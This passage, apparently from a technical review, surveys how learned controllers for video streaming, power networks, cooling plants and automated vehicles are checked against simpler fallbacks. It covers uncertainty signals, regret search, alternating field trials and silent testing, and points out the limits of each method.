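*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) reports an early test of switching from a learned controller to a fallback. The learned controller was Pensieve, which picks the quality of each chunk of a streamed video. The fallback was a simple buffer-based rule, which picks the quality based on how much video the player has stored. A viewing session's score was its video quality minus penalties for stalls and for jumps in quality.

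They used six sets of network speeds. Two came from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and the other four were drawn at random from different probability distributions. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six. When the training and test sets matched, Pensieve beat the fallback every time. In the 30 mismatched pairs, the fallback usually won, though they give no exact count. The fallback won nine of the ten mismatched pairs in which Pensieve was trained on the Belgian set or one particular random set. In some of these, Pensieve scored worse than a player that picked qualities at random.

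Rotman and colleagues then tried three signals for detecting such a mismatch while the video plays. One of them, novelty detection, compares recent download speeds with the training data. At each step it takes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten speeds, and a classifier checks whether the recent sequence of these values lies inside a boundary drawn around most of the training data. If three results in a row fall outside, the fallback takes over. Each step corresponds to one chunk of about four seconds, so this rule delays the switch by about 12 seconds of video.

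The two other signals measure disagreement among neural networks that differ only in their random starting values. Agent disagreement compares the actions that five separately trained versions of Pensieve would choose. Value disagreement compares five predictions of a single Pensieve's future score. For both signals, the monitor discards the two most extreme outputs and adds up how far the other three lie from their average. The fallback takes over when the variance of this sum over the last five steps stays above a limit for a set number of steps. This rule would apparently miss a large but constant disagreement, because its variance is zero.

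To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three gave the same score when training and test conditions matched. That score was above the fallback's but below plain Pensieve's, so unnecessary handovers lowered the score even in familiar conditions. Across the 30 mismatched pairs, every signal improved on plain Pensieve's mean, median and worst result. Novelty detection had the best mean and the best worst case, while value disagreement had the best single result. Agent disagreement did worst overall, with a mean below that of random choices, although its median was slightly higher than the others'.

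Rotman and colleagues conjecture that separately trained agents can learn different policies that are all good. The five agents would then disagree even on familiar networks, and a threshold calibrated on those networks would have to tolerate so much disagreement that it would miss unfamiliar ones. An alarm on disagreement between the learned controller and the fallback has a similar weakness, as seen in the chiller plant. Agent disagreement also required the most training time. Each extra agent took about eight hours, compared with four hours for a value function and under eight seconds for the novelty detector.

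None of the three signals uses information about the buffer-based rule. If three value predictions are 50, 51 and 52, for example, their distances from the average add up to only 2, so the signal indicates confidence even if the fallback would score 70. With predictions of 20, 50 and 80, the distances add up to 60, but switching would be a mistake if the fallback would score only 10. The signals are only proxies for the performance gap between the learned controller and the fallback. They work when unfamiliar conditions usually favour the fallback, as was the case in this experiment.

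### How closely uncertainty follows the loss

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) provides a more direct check of whether uncertainty tracks lost performance. It simulates local electricity networks in which a learned controller sets generators, batteries and transformers. The fallback is an optimiser that looks for the cheapest settings within the network's limits. It considers only the current period, so it can't plan to charge a battery now for use in the evening.

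The live signal comes from an ensemble of learned predictors. Each one predicts a whole probability distribution of future reward for the proposed command, and the signal is their spread:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W(P_b, P_\star)^2$$

Here $P_b$ is one of $B$ predicted distributions, $P_\star$ is their average, and $W$ is a distance between distributions. If each prediction were a single number, $U$ would be the ordinary variance. Zhang separates $U$ from the randomness of weather and demand, which can make rewards unpredictable even in conditions familiar to the controller.

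Zhang uses gaps to a reference policy offline, to decide how much uncertainty is too much. From each held-out state $s$, the two gaps are

$$\Delta R = \max(0,\; J_R^\star - J_R^\pi), \qquad \Delta C = \max(0,\; J_C^\pi - J_C^\star)$$

where $J_R$ is total reward, $J_C$ is the total penalty for violating network limits, $\pi$ is the learned controller and the star marks the reference. The reference is meant to be optimal and is not the fallback. A positive gap therefore shows that the learned controller could have done better, but not that a handover would help. Both formulas also replace negative values with zero, so they can't show how much the learned controller saves when it does well.

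To set the threshold, Zhang collects held-out states in which either gap is more than three times the acceptable level and calculates the uncertainty for each. The operator then chooses a miss rate. With 200 such states and a miss rate of 0.10, the threshold would leave the 20 least uncertain states to the learned controller and give the other 180 to the fallback. Zhang repeats this for every trained model, because the raw uncertainty values of separately trained ensembles are not comparable.

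At a miss rate of 0.10, the fallback took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the gap in penalties and 90.7% of the gap in reward among the critical states. At a miss rate of 0.20, the fallback took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the penalty gap. These are large improvements, but at the lower miss rate the fallback nearly replaced the controller it is supposed to back up. Zhang doesn't split the 75.8% into normal and disturbed episodes, so it isn't clear how many takeovers were unnecessary.

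In a separate test, the largest ensemble falsely flagged about 6% of normal episodes when set to catch 95% of unusual ones. A conventional detector that estimates how common an input was in the training data did equally well. But when Zhang ranked unusual episodes by how much reward the learned controller lost, the ensemble's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss, while the conventional detectors' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 no relation. For violations of network limits, the ensemble's correlation was 0.46 and the conventional detectors' were close to zero.

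This helps explain why simple novelty detection worked for video, where almost any unfamiliar network seems to have hurt Pensieve. In the power network, some unusual days were harmless and others were expensive, and the novelty detectors couldn't distinguish them. Even the better signal leaves a lot of the loss unexplained. It would be a reasonable early warning, particularly since it needs no estimate of the fallback's cost, but an operator who wants to know which controller is cheaper would still need the gap.

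### Identical conditions for every controller

ReGuard, a system by Hè and colleagues, measures lost performance under identical conditions. For a scenario $e$, which is a sequence of network conditions, the regret of a learned controller $\pi$ is

$$R(e) = J(\pi_e^\star; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

where $J$ is total reward and $\pi_e^\star$ is the best reference policy for that scenario. As with the gap, a positive value means that the learned controller does worse. Finding the best possible policy for every scenario would take too much computation, so ReGuard normally runs several established hand-written controllers and uses the best result. The true optimum can only be better, which makes the measured regret a lower bound.

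Regret against the best of several controllers differs from the gap to a single fallback. Suppose three reference controllers score 80, 60 and 55 in a scenario and the learned controller scores 65. The regret is 15, but if the operator's only fallback is the one that scores 60, handing over would lose 5 points. The best reference can also change between scenarios, and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

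Hè and colleagues tested Pensieve and two other learned controllers, Sage and Park. Pensieve's reference is an oracle that is given the bandwidth for the next few chunks and tries every combination of qualities. Sage sets how fast a computer sends data over a network, and its references are three conventional algorithms, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Park assigns incoming jobs to servers, and its references are simple rules such as choosing the server that would finish the job soonest.

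Each sending algorithm runs over its own emulated link, with its own queue and connection history, so one algorithm's traffic can't delay another's. A coordinator applies every change in bandwidth, delay or loss to all the links at the same step, and the software discards the comparison if the links fall out of step. Park and its references run in a simulator instead, starting from identical snapshots of the servers and receiving the same jobs.

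A search algorithm then builds scenarios step by step and receives a higher reward for larger regret. Rewarding regret avoids a common problem in stress testing, where a search for low scores mostly finds network failures that no controller could have handled. The worst regret the search finds is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of the true worst case. $\varepsilon$ is how far the search falls short of the best it could have found, and $\delta$ is how far the references fall short of the optimum in the worst scenario. The guarantee is conditional because neither number is known in practice.

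The gaps were far larger than on normal traces, which are recordings or typical workloads:

| Controller | Mean gap, normal traces | Mean gap, scenarios found by ReGuard | Reduction after one round of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, logarithmic scale | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% |
| Sage | 1.66% | 63.84% | 80.0% |
| Park | 0.29% | 43.49% | 79.1% |

Pensieve's result corresponds to a gap more than 5,600 times the normal one, partly because of how the score works. In the most extreme mismatch, the bandwidth was only 1 kilobit per second (kbps). Pensieve chose the highest quality, 4,300 kbps, and the oracle chose the lowest, 300 kbps. A four-second chunk would take nearly five hours to download at the highest quality and 20 minutes at the lowest. With a penalty of 4.3 points per second of stalling, that single decision puts Pensieve about 69,000 points behind the oracle, while a perfect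 session of 48 chunks scores only about 206. A real viewer would have given up in both cases. Across stretches of scarce bandwidth in general, Pensieve chose 423 kbps on average and the oracle 301. The oracle's foresight also makes the gap larger than it would be for any fallback that could run in practice.

The results for Sage and Park are easier to interpret because the mistakes were clearly avoidable, and simple rules avoided most of them. In one scenario, the capacity of Sage's link dropped suddenly from 150 to 5 megabits per second (Mbps). Both Sage and BBR cut the amount of data they allowed in transit. BBR recovered to half its earlier amount within 50 milliseconds, but Sage took over nine seconds. In the scenarios found for Park, it sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% on normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98% of those decisions.

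ReGuard uses these comparisons to write rules for correcting the learned controller. It looks for states in which the controller did badly and a reference did well, then learns which combinations of inputs identify them. One rule slightly increases Sage's sending rate when packet loss has just surged, delay is low, and the delivery rate is among the lowest 10% of normal values. ReGuard adjusts the learned controller's commands without handing control to another controller, and it leaves them unchanged if no rule applies.

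After one round, the rules removed 79–85% of the gap in held-out scenarios of the kind used to learn them. They also reduced the gap on normal traces by 19–36%, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios often made normal performance worse. The rules protected less well against some other scenarios, removing only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's in those found by Indago, a rival search tool. Hè and colleagues therefore repeated the search against the protected controller and learned new rules from what it found. After three rounds, the gap in newly found scenarios fell to 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park.

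### Why the reference controllers stay offline

During operation, ReGuard only checks its rules. Hè and colleagues keep the reference controllers offline because running many copies of a network takes a lot of computing power, whereas checking a rule means comparing a few numbers. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds and uses 41% of that time by itself, or about 50% with the rules. Hè and colleagues also argue that the controller's current inputs summarise recent history, so the rules don't need to follow a whole trajectory. Pensieve's reference controller also needs to know the bandwidth of the next few chunks, which no live system does.

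A live comparison would help protect against failures that the offline search missed. If a new application changed the traffic a year after deployment, the old rules might no longer apply, but a reference controller running under current conditions could still reveal a drop in performance. It would also show the size of the drop, which would help the operator decide whether to hand over or retrain.

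The 10-millisecond limit matters less for a gap monitor than for ReGuard. ReGuard has to correct a command before Sage sends it, but a gap monitor could run on another machine with a delay of several seconds. Fast handovers would need a separate check anyway.

The harder problem is that the link's capacity is known in emulation but not in live use. Suppose Sage has backed off too far and sends 8 Mbps over a link that could carry 150 Mbps. If the monitor takes the logged delivery rate of 8 Mbps as the link's capacity, a shadow run of BBR will also get about 8 Mbps, and the estimated gap will be near zero when the true gap is up to 142 Mbps. Low delay suggests that the link has spare capacity, but not how much. ReGuard's rule can use low delay as a cue to send somewhat faster without estimating the gap. A gap monitor would need a better estimate of capacity, perhaps from giving BBR control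 for a few seconds at random times.

### Live comparisons of value and of past performance

*Stepping Out of the Shadows* compares two controllers at every step, using estimated values instead of measured results. In its simulated task, an agent crosses a square field to reach a target, usually with an obstacle somewhere on the field. The conventional controller heads straight for the target and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way. The learner takes control when the learned value function $Q$ scores its move higher than the conventional controller's.

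The combined controller used the conventional controller's move in over 90% of steps and let the learner act mainly behind the obstacle. It reached the target more often than the conventional controller did alone. The same learning algorithm failed completely when it trained without the conventional controller and received a reward only for reaching the target.

The experiment provides limited evidence for a live alarm. The learner is the new controller, and the task never changes, so there is no drift to detect. The rule also has no margin, so when two moves are almost equally good, a small error in $Q$ determines which controller acts. Early in training, when $Q$ was close to its random starting values, this rule used more of the learner's moves than an alternative in which the learner itself decided when to act. An outdated value function could cause similar mistakes after drift, because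 the rule would still choose the move with the higher value even if neither value was reliable.

That alternative worked slightly better in the end, but when the learner was rewarded only for reaching the target, it tended to rely entirely on the conventional controller and stop searching for improvements. Penalizing large deviations from the conventional controller's actions fixed this.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, which compares a learned robot controller with its own past performance instead of a fallback, leaves that controller unchanged and adds corrections to its commands. A gain $g_t$ sets their strength:

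$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[\bar R_t < \bar R^\star - \delta] - \lambda g_t$$

The bracket equals 1 when the smoothed reward $\bar R_t$ is more than $\delta$ below the best observed value $\bar R^\star$, and 0 otherwise. During a lasting fault, the gain rises towards $\kappa/\lambda$. Once performance recovers, the gain shrinks by a fraction $\lambda$ per step. A brief drop in reward therefore has little effect.

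The study tested this on simulated robots with weakened motors, stiffer joints or changed friction. With weakened motors, the average score of a two-legged running robot doubled from 3,612 to 7,239, although the abstract gives improvements of up to 66% for this robot. For a humanoid with the same kind of fault, the score rose from 8,168 to 13,981, but results varied widely between runs.

Most of this benefit came from the corrections themselves, which respond to errors in the robot's joint positions, rather than from monitoring performance. The running robot still scored 5,843 with weakened motors without the component that regulates the corrections. Removing it lowered the score by only 3–5% with stiffer joints or changed friction.

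Comparing a controller with its own best performance suits a robot that repeats the same movement, but it would work poorly for a chiller plant. If the plant once used 70 kWh an hour during a mild night, using 90 on an ordinary summer afternoon would look like a permanent fault. The gap between the controller and the fallback avoids this because the fallback's estimated energy use also rises on a summer afternoon.

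### Testing the gap as an alarm

None of these five studies uses a live estimate of the gap to a fallback as its alarm, so none reports how often such an alarm would be false or how long it would take to detect a harmful change. Their results support parts of the idea by showing that learned controllers can lose a lot of performance that simpler ones would keep, and that switching or correcting commands can recover much of it. They do not settle whether a monitor could detect the loss from the autonomous controller's log alone.

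An emulator would be a good place to test how accurately the monitor estimates the gap in cost between the autonomous controller and the fallback. One copy of the system would run under each controller. The monitor would estimate the gap from the autonomous controller's log alone, while the experimenter measured the true gap from both copies. Introducing a fault at a known time would show how long the monitor takes to detect it. The tests should also include harmless changes, such as a heatwave that raises both controllers' costs equally, to check that the monitor doesn't flag them as controller failures.

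Measuring the delay would be fairly easy. If delays varied by about 5 hours from run to run, 100 faults would give the average to within about half an hour. Measuring the false alarm rate would take longer because false alarms should be rare. At one every 930 hours, as in the earlier chiller example, collecting 25 would take about 23,000 hours and still leave the rate uncertain by about 20%. A real-time emulator would need ten days on 100 machines, but a building simulation could run much faster.

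The monitor's plant model would have to differ from the emulated plant. If both used the same equations, the monitor would estimate the gap almost perfectly, and the experiment would leave out the errors that cause most problems in practice. The emulated chillers could gradually get dirty while the monitor's model still described clean ones. A harder test would be to damage a machine that only the fallback uses.

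### What emulation cannot settle

When controllers run under identical conditions, the experimenter can attribute a difference in performance to the controllers and reproduce the same failure after a repair. This isn't possible in a field trial, because the weather differs between runs. But a simulated network contains only the effects its designers put in, and wrong assumptions can reverse a result. The video simulator described earlier, which replayed recorded download speeds, predicted more stalls for an algorithm that stalled less in real use.

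A search for bad scenarios also doesn't show how often they happen. If the conditions that ReGuard found for Sage occurred for one hour in a thousand, and conditions were otherwise normal, Sage's average gap would rise only from 1.66% to 1.72%. An alarm based on the average gap would almost certainly miss this increase, which might not matter to the operator. If the same conditions returned every evening, the loss would be serious. Operators can exclude unrealistic bandwidths or loss rates from the search, but they need records from their own network to know how common the remaining scenarios are.

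## Field evidence from cooling plants and road vehicles

Luo and colleagues ran three-month trials in which a learned controller alternated with existing rules from Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The trials took place at two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

### Taking turns at two cooling plants

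Because a week has an odd number of days, alternating the controllers daily splits each day of the week evenly between them, including the quiet Sundays. Neighbouring days also tend to have similar weather. Discarding the two hours after each changeover removed about 8% of the data.

Luo and colleagues averaged the differences between comparable hours, giving more weight to the temperatures and cooling loads at which the plant spent more time. The overall savings of 9% and 13% therefore depend on the weather during the trials. Suppose a controller saves 15% in mild hours and 5% in hot ones. If 70% of hours are mild, it saves 12% overall. In a hotter season with only 30% mild hours, it saves 8%, even though its savings in each type of hour are the same.

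The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the published breakdown of savings by weather covers 19 July to 1 November 2021. The average gap over such a period would be a poor estimate of the normal gap for the next summer. Matching by load can also hide energy wasted by a controller that overcools the building, as described earlier.

At one site, the cumulative saving rose during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller may have improved with more data, that software fixes may have helped, or that autumn weather may have left more room for savings. They could not separate these causes. The controller retrained every day on all the data it had collected, so the trial did not compare two fixed programs.

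A controller that improves over time complicates the choice of a baseline for a live gap signal. If the gap improves from −6 kWh an hour in the first month to −12 by the third, a monitor that still treats −6 as normal won't raise an alarm when the controller loses half its savings. Refitting the baseline every week would hide slow drift, so it is probably better to set a new one after a known improvement, such as a software release, once engineers have checked that the plant is healthy.

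### Changes in the plant that would move the gap

Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. Such tuning also affects a live monitor. If someone improves the fallback rules so that they need 95 kWh an hour instead of 100, a correct estimate of the gap changes from −10 to −5, even though the autonomous controller performs as well as before. The monitor should therefore record which version of the fallback it is simulating.

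A sensor error can also account for part of a learned controller's advantage. In one case, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), but the sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one in the main pipe. A chiller set to 45 °F therefore delivered water at 43 °F by the main sensor. The learned controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which still met the limit. This saved energy compared with a controller that relied on the chillers' sensors, because warmer water takes less energy to produce.

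If a technician recalibrates the chillers' sensors, the learned controller may keep its setpoint at 47 °F until it adapts. The water would then actually be at 47 °F, which breaks the limit. The controller's energy use would hardly change and might even fall, because warmer water takes less chiller work, so the gap could look better while the water is too warm. Once the controller has adapted, both controllers deliver water at 45 °F and the saving from the old error is gone. The gap then settles at a higher value even though nothing is wrong. An operator could explain both changes from a maintenance log, but from the gap alone would infer an improvement followed by a deterioration.

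Fouling, which can cause false alarms in a shadow estimate, matters less in alternating trials because the two controllers run the chiller on neighbouring days, when it is almost equally dirty. Alternation doesn't remove every source of error, though. Engineers changed the software that converts the learned controller's decisions into equipment commands several times during the trials. A mistake in that software could worsen the learned controller's results without affecting the rule-based controller.

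### The price of a real comparison

Alternation is slow because each day gives only about one independent comparison. Suppose that, after matching for weather, the average hourly cost of a day under either controller has a standard deviation of 10 kWh. With 45 days each, the standard error of the difference is

$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}+\frac{1}{45}} \approx 2.1 \text{ kWh}$$

so a measured saving of 10 kWh could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 14. Distinguishing a gap of −2 from a healthy −10 with a standard error of 4 would take about 25 days of alternation. The CUSUM in the chiller example detected the same shift in about 10 hours.

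The trial also uses extra energy. If the learned controller saves 240 kWh a day, running the rules for 45 days uses an extra 10,800 kWh. Running the rules on only one day in twenty, as suggested earlier, would use far less extra energy, but reaching the same standard error of 4 would then take more than four months. A shadow estimate is available every hour and uses no extra energy, but if its plant model is wrong, more hours of data make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

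Luo and colleagues faced this limit when they wanted to know which features of their controller had helped. To test this properly, they would have had to run two versions long enough to cover a variety of conditions, while the equipment and sensors kept changing. They judged this infeasible and report no such comparisons.

Some decisions also have effects that last longer than a day. The order in which the chillers take turns can change only every few weeks, because the plant has to balance their running time. The learned controller did not make that decision in the trials. Alternating controllers daily would have been the wrong way to evaluate it, because most of the effects of one controller's choice would have appeared on the other's days.

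### A model that ignored the commands

A shadow estimate would have been difficult at these plants because Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on such simulators among the limits on the field's successes. Luo and colleagues did have neural networks that predicted energy use from the state of the plant and a proposed command, which is what a gap monitor needs.

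At first, the networks learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant and often ignored the commands completely. Their historical data came from less than a year of operation under the rules, which left many settings constant. Commands that never change aren't needed to predict energy use, so the prediction error was still low and the failure would be easy to miss.

A monitor with such a network would estimate the same energy use for both controllers' commands, so the predicted difference would be zero whether the autonomous controller was saving 10 kWh an hour or wasting 20. This is a real example of why a network's low error under one controller is weak evidence that it will be accurate under another.

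To find the problem, Luo and colleagues tested whether predictions responded correctly to a change of command. For example, they took a recorded moment when the chillers were set to 42 °F and moved the setting by half a degree in either direction. They compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from engineering knowledge and plant data. They built an automatic test from a few dozen such relationships, and its combined score was the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They accepted some changes that improved this score but increased the ordinary prediction error.

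Two remedies helped. Luo and colleagues kept only the inputs that mattered for each prediction, 50 of the 176 available measurements. They also trained only on data from the learned controller, even though the rules had produced about ten times as much. The learned controller tried a promising alternative 5% of the time, so its data was more varied. They think that in the rules' data, settings moved together too closely for the networks to separate their effects.

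An operator could test a plant model in the same way before using it to estimate the gap. If the autonomous controller's setpoint for condenser water is 22 °C and the rules' setpoint is 25 °C, the model should correctly predict the cost of that change in a range of weather. The operator could check these predictions against data from days when the rules ran the plant.

The networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so their predictions didn't capture the benefit of cooling the building now to save energy two hours later. That was adequate for most settings, but not for deciding how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. The system used a separate set of hand-written rules for that decision. A gap monitor would have to simulate this slower part as well.

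### What returned command to the rules

The rules ran both plants by default. When the learned controller was ready, it sent recommendations, but these took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Command returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command, which could happen because of a software bug or contradictory limits. Luo and colleagues or Trane staff could also switch the learned controller off whenever its recommendations worried them, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

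High energy use did not trigger an automatic return to the rules. Automatic checks caught many faults in the data, but the team found some others only through close monitoring or because the plant had gone back to its rules.

Both controllers, including the rule-based one, sometimes violated the specified limits, at comparable rates. Some of these limits were too tight, and the team worked with Trane to correct them. An automatic handover doesn't help if the limit is so tight that the fallback violates it too. Before using a limit as a trigger, an operator should check how often the fallback violates it in normal operation.

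The team also regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the rules to check that the controller worked properly and to understand its savings. Several times, they found that the rules had used commands that the learned controller would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Trane and the team then relaxed those limits. Looking for differences in actions can therefore be a good way to find configuration mistakes. This routine was the closest the trials came to a shadow comparison, but it did not estimate the gap in cost.

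From 2016, software recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators vetted and applied them. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, the software controlled the cooling directly.

The 2018 system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded actions that it had low confidence in or that would break its safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. The automatic failover described earlier was designed to avoid sudden changes when transferring control, and operators could also leave AI control at any time.

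Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, none of which compares the running cost with what the rules would have cost. They also don't report how often the failover happened. Their account is good evidence that a large operator considered automatic failover practical, but it doesn't show how well the failover worked.

The reported savings are also hard to compare with those of the later trials. Gamble and Gao report in a company blog post that performance rose over nine months from 12% better than the historical baseline to around 30% better. That baseline is the period before AI control, and the comparison did not use alternating days, so changes to the equipment or its maintenance could have contributed. Luo and colleagues also worked for the companies involved (DeepMind, Google and Trane), but they published their comparison method and the conditions in which savings were smaller, which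 makes their percentages the better guide to what a controller adds.

The graph in Google's account shows a trailing twelve-month average, which would make a poor alarm. If a controller that had been saving 30% suddenly saved nothing, the average would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points a month, and the problem would show up much sooner in the monthly energy bill.

### Virtual vehicles that receive real sensor data

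New driving software can be tested by letting it make decisions that the vehicle doesn't carry out. This avoids the crash risk of letting it drive on alternating days. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes manufacturers delivering disabled functions in customers' vehicles to collect data on the road.

*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops such a method at TU Darmstadt. A human driver or an earlier automated system drives the real vehicle. The software under test receives data from the real sensors but controls only a virtual vehicle, not the real steering or brakes. The shadow is therefore the new automation, as in other pre-release tests.

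The two vehicles soon separate. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² and the virtual vehicle keeps its speed, the gap between them is $t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, or 1 m after one second and 25 m after five. The sensors still measure everything from the real vehicle's position. If they detect a parked car 50 m ahead and the virtual vehicle is 9 m in front of the real one, the software should be given a distance of 41 m. Wang uses a coordinate transformation to make this correction.

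The correction can adjust the position of an object that the sensors have detected, but if a lorry hides an object from the real vehicle, the correction can't reveal it, even if it would be visible from the virtual one. Other drivers also respond to the real vehicle. If it slows down and the car behind slows too, the recording no longer shows how that car would have responded to a vehicle that kept going. Both problems get worse as the real and virtual vehicles move further apart.

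Each virtual vehicle therefore has a limited lifetime, after which a new one starts from the real vehicle's state. Wang's two key parameters are this lifetime and the birth cycle, which governs when new virtual vehicles start. A hypothetical example shows why both matter.

A driver travelling at 15 m/s sees an obstacle 40 m ahead and brakes gently at 3 m/s², stopping just before it. The software under test has a fault and detects obstacles only within 15 m, then brakes at 6 m/s², the car's maximum.

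| Virtual vehicle starts | Speed at the start | Distance to the obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the driver begins to brake | 15 m/s | 40 m | Hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s after about 3 s |
| 2 s later | 9 m/s | 16 m | Stops with about 8 m to spare |

The second virtual vehicle looks safe because it starts after the driver has already acted cautiously. A test would miss the fault if it started only this vehicle, or if it started the first one but ended it after two seconds and looked only for collisions. Starting a new virtual vehicle every second and running each for five seconds would solve both problems in this case, but would require simulating five vehicles at once.

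### Triggers, tests and coverage

Wang defines software triggers that can fire before any virtual collision, based on a criticality index that measures how dangerous the situation has become. A buffer stores recent data and overwrites the oldest, so when a trigger fires, the vehicle can save data from the seconds before it.

A simple measure is the time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed of approach. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a vehicle-testing platform, counts values below 2.5 seconds as hazardous. In the example above, this threshold would also flag the careful driver. After one second of braking, the real car is 26.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 12 m/s, so its time to collision is 2.2 seconds, even though it is about to stop safely.

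The braking needed to avoid a collision separates the two cases better. The driver never needs more than 3 m/s². The first virtual vehicle needs the car's full 6 m/s² after 1.4 seconds, when it is 18.75 m from the obstacle and still hasn't reacted. A trigger at that point would catch the fault even with a two-second lifetime. Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, describes a more general measure based on acceleration that also includes ways of avoiding a collision other than braking. It notes that many existing measures cover only movement along the road or work only after the event.

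Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, demonstrated the method in two simulated cases and one real one. They report that it could assess safety during the drive and that the triggers found critical scenarios. Three cases show that the method can work but are too few to estimate how often the triggers would miss a danger or give a false alarm. Wang also used simulations and road tests to study the method's coverage and treats silent testing as one of several methods needed for validation.

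Silent testing is easier for software that only interprets sensor data. The German project behind *Verification and validation* tested an algorithm that detects lane markings. Nothing acts on the algorithm's output, so it can't affect the next camera image. The test therefore needs no lifetime, because no virtual vehicle can drift away from the real one. The remaining difficulty is knowing where the lane markings really were.

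Reversing the roles to test a fallback would require longer lifetimes for the virtual vehicle. A fallback that brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s² needs five seconds to stop. If the autonomous controller holds 15 m/s, the real car is by then 37.5 m ahead of the virtual one. In the recorded data, a car following the real one would drive through the stationary virtual vehicle, and the monitor would record a rear-end collision that a real driver might have avoided. The emergency stop, the most important manoeuvre in a fallback, is therefore one of the hardest to judge from real traffic data. A simulator in which other drivers react would avoid this artefact, but it needs a reliable model of those drivers.

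### Continuing the drive after a takeover

In many road tests, the automation drives and a person is the fallback. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, cite Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which from 2020 let experienced drivers try the latest software. Unlike in silent testing, the software's commands reach the car. When the driver takes over, the test stops at the most interesting moment, without showing what the software would have done next.

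Cui and colleagues cite statistics in which drivers initiated 77% of takeovers on their own judgement, without a system failure, so not every takeover should count as a failure of the automation. Their platform therefore continues the drive in simulation after a takeover, a method they call parallel deduction. It sends the positions of the vehicles at the takeover to a traffic simulator, where the driving software carries on and the simulated vehicles respond to it.

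In their example, a learned controller was turning left at a T-junction as an oncoming car approached. The safety operator took over and slowed down, and the other car went through first at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the learned controller braked more gently than the operator had and went first, and the oncoming car slowed to let it pass. Cui and colleagues conclude that the software could have handled the junction and treat the takeover as inappropriate.

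That conclusion depends on the simulated driver giving way. In another test, a car at an intersection sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to get through first, and a different driving algorithm failed to slow down for it. If the driver at the T-junction had done the same, the takeover might have prevented a collision. Repeating the simulation with a range of plausible drivers would give a more convincing result. If the software crashed in 5 of 100 versions, the operator was right to intervene, even though the most likely outcome was harmless.

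To check the platform, Cui and colleagues ran five types of traffic scenario both on the platform and with real vehicles. The trajectories were very similar, with correlations between 0.985 and 0.993, although the platform's vehicles oscillated more, mainly because of delays and simplified vehicle models. But the researchers calculated these correlations after aligning the trajectories with a method that stretches and compresses time. A car that arrives a second late can still match well after this alignment, and at 19 km/h it travels 5.3 m in that second, more than the length of many cars. Timing decides which vehicle goes first at a junction, so the correlations may overstate how well the platform predicts a close encounter.

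In another test on the same platform, several vehicles coordinated their way through an intersection using a method that had done well in simulation. One real car slowed down a little more gently than its simulated version, which caused another to make an emergency stop in the middle of the intersection, though all the vehicles got through safely. In the survey of 100 researchers and practitioners by Liao and colleagues, this gap between simulation and real-world testing was one of seven main areas where participants wanted better methods.

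Parallel deduction could still be useful after a gap alarm. Once the fallback is in command, the autonomous controller becomes the shadow, and the operator needs to estimate how it would have performed before deciding whether to return control to it. Starting the simulation at the handover gives both controllers the same initial state. The result may be more reliable for a chiller plant than for a road junction, where the simulation must also predict other drivers.

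### When the fallback is a person

In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory and a test track to test a system for driverless parcel delivery. Because nobody on board can take over, an onboard monitor can transfer control to a remote operator. The monitor checks safety requirements, including whether a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles. As with the cooling plants, a safety condition triggers the handover, rather than an estimate that the operator would drive better.

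A gap would be hard to calculate here because it would need a model of what a human operator would have done at every moment. *Verification and validation* proposes a model for testing before release, in which a careful and competent driver faces the same scenarios as the automation. If the automation crashes in a scenario that the model driver survives, the automation is at fault. This resembles a gap measured in collisions, though it uses prepared scenarios instead of live traffic. The result would depend heavily on how good the model driver is. If an ideal driver who never gets distracted stood in for a remote operator with a delayed video feed, the operator would look like a much better fallback than they are.

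Which driver is better also seems to depend on the conditions. Aniculaesei and colleagues cite an accident study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles were less likely than human drivers to cause accidents in rain, but had an accident rate 5.25 times higher at dawn and dusk. A system that relied on a single average gap might leave the automation in control at dusk because it was better overall, or call in a person during rain because the automation was worse overall, even though it would have been safer in those conditions.

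## Accidents and experiments that show how a comparison fails

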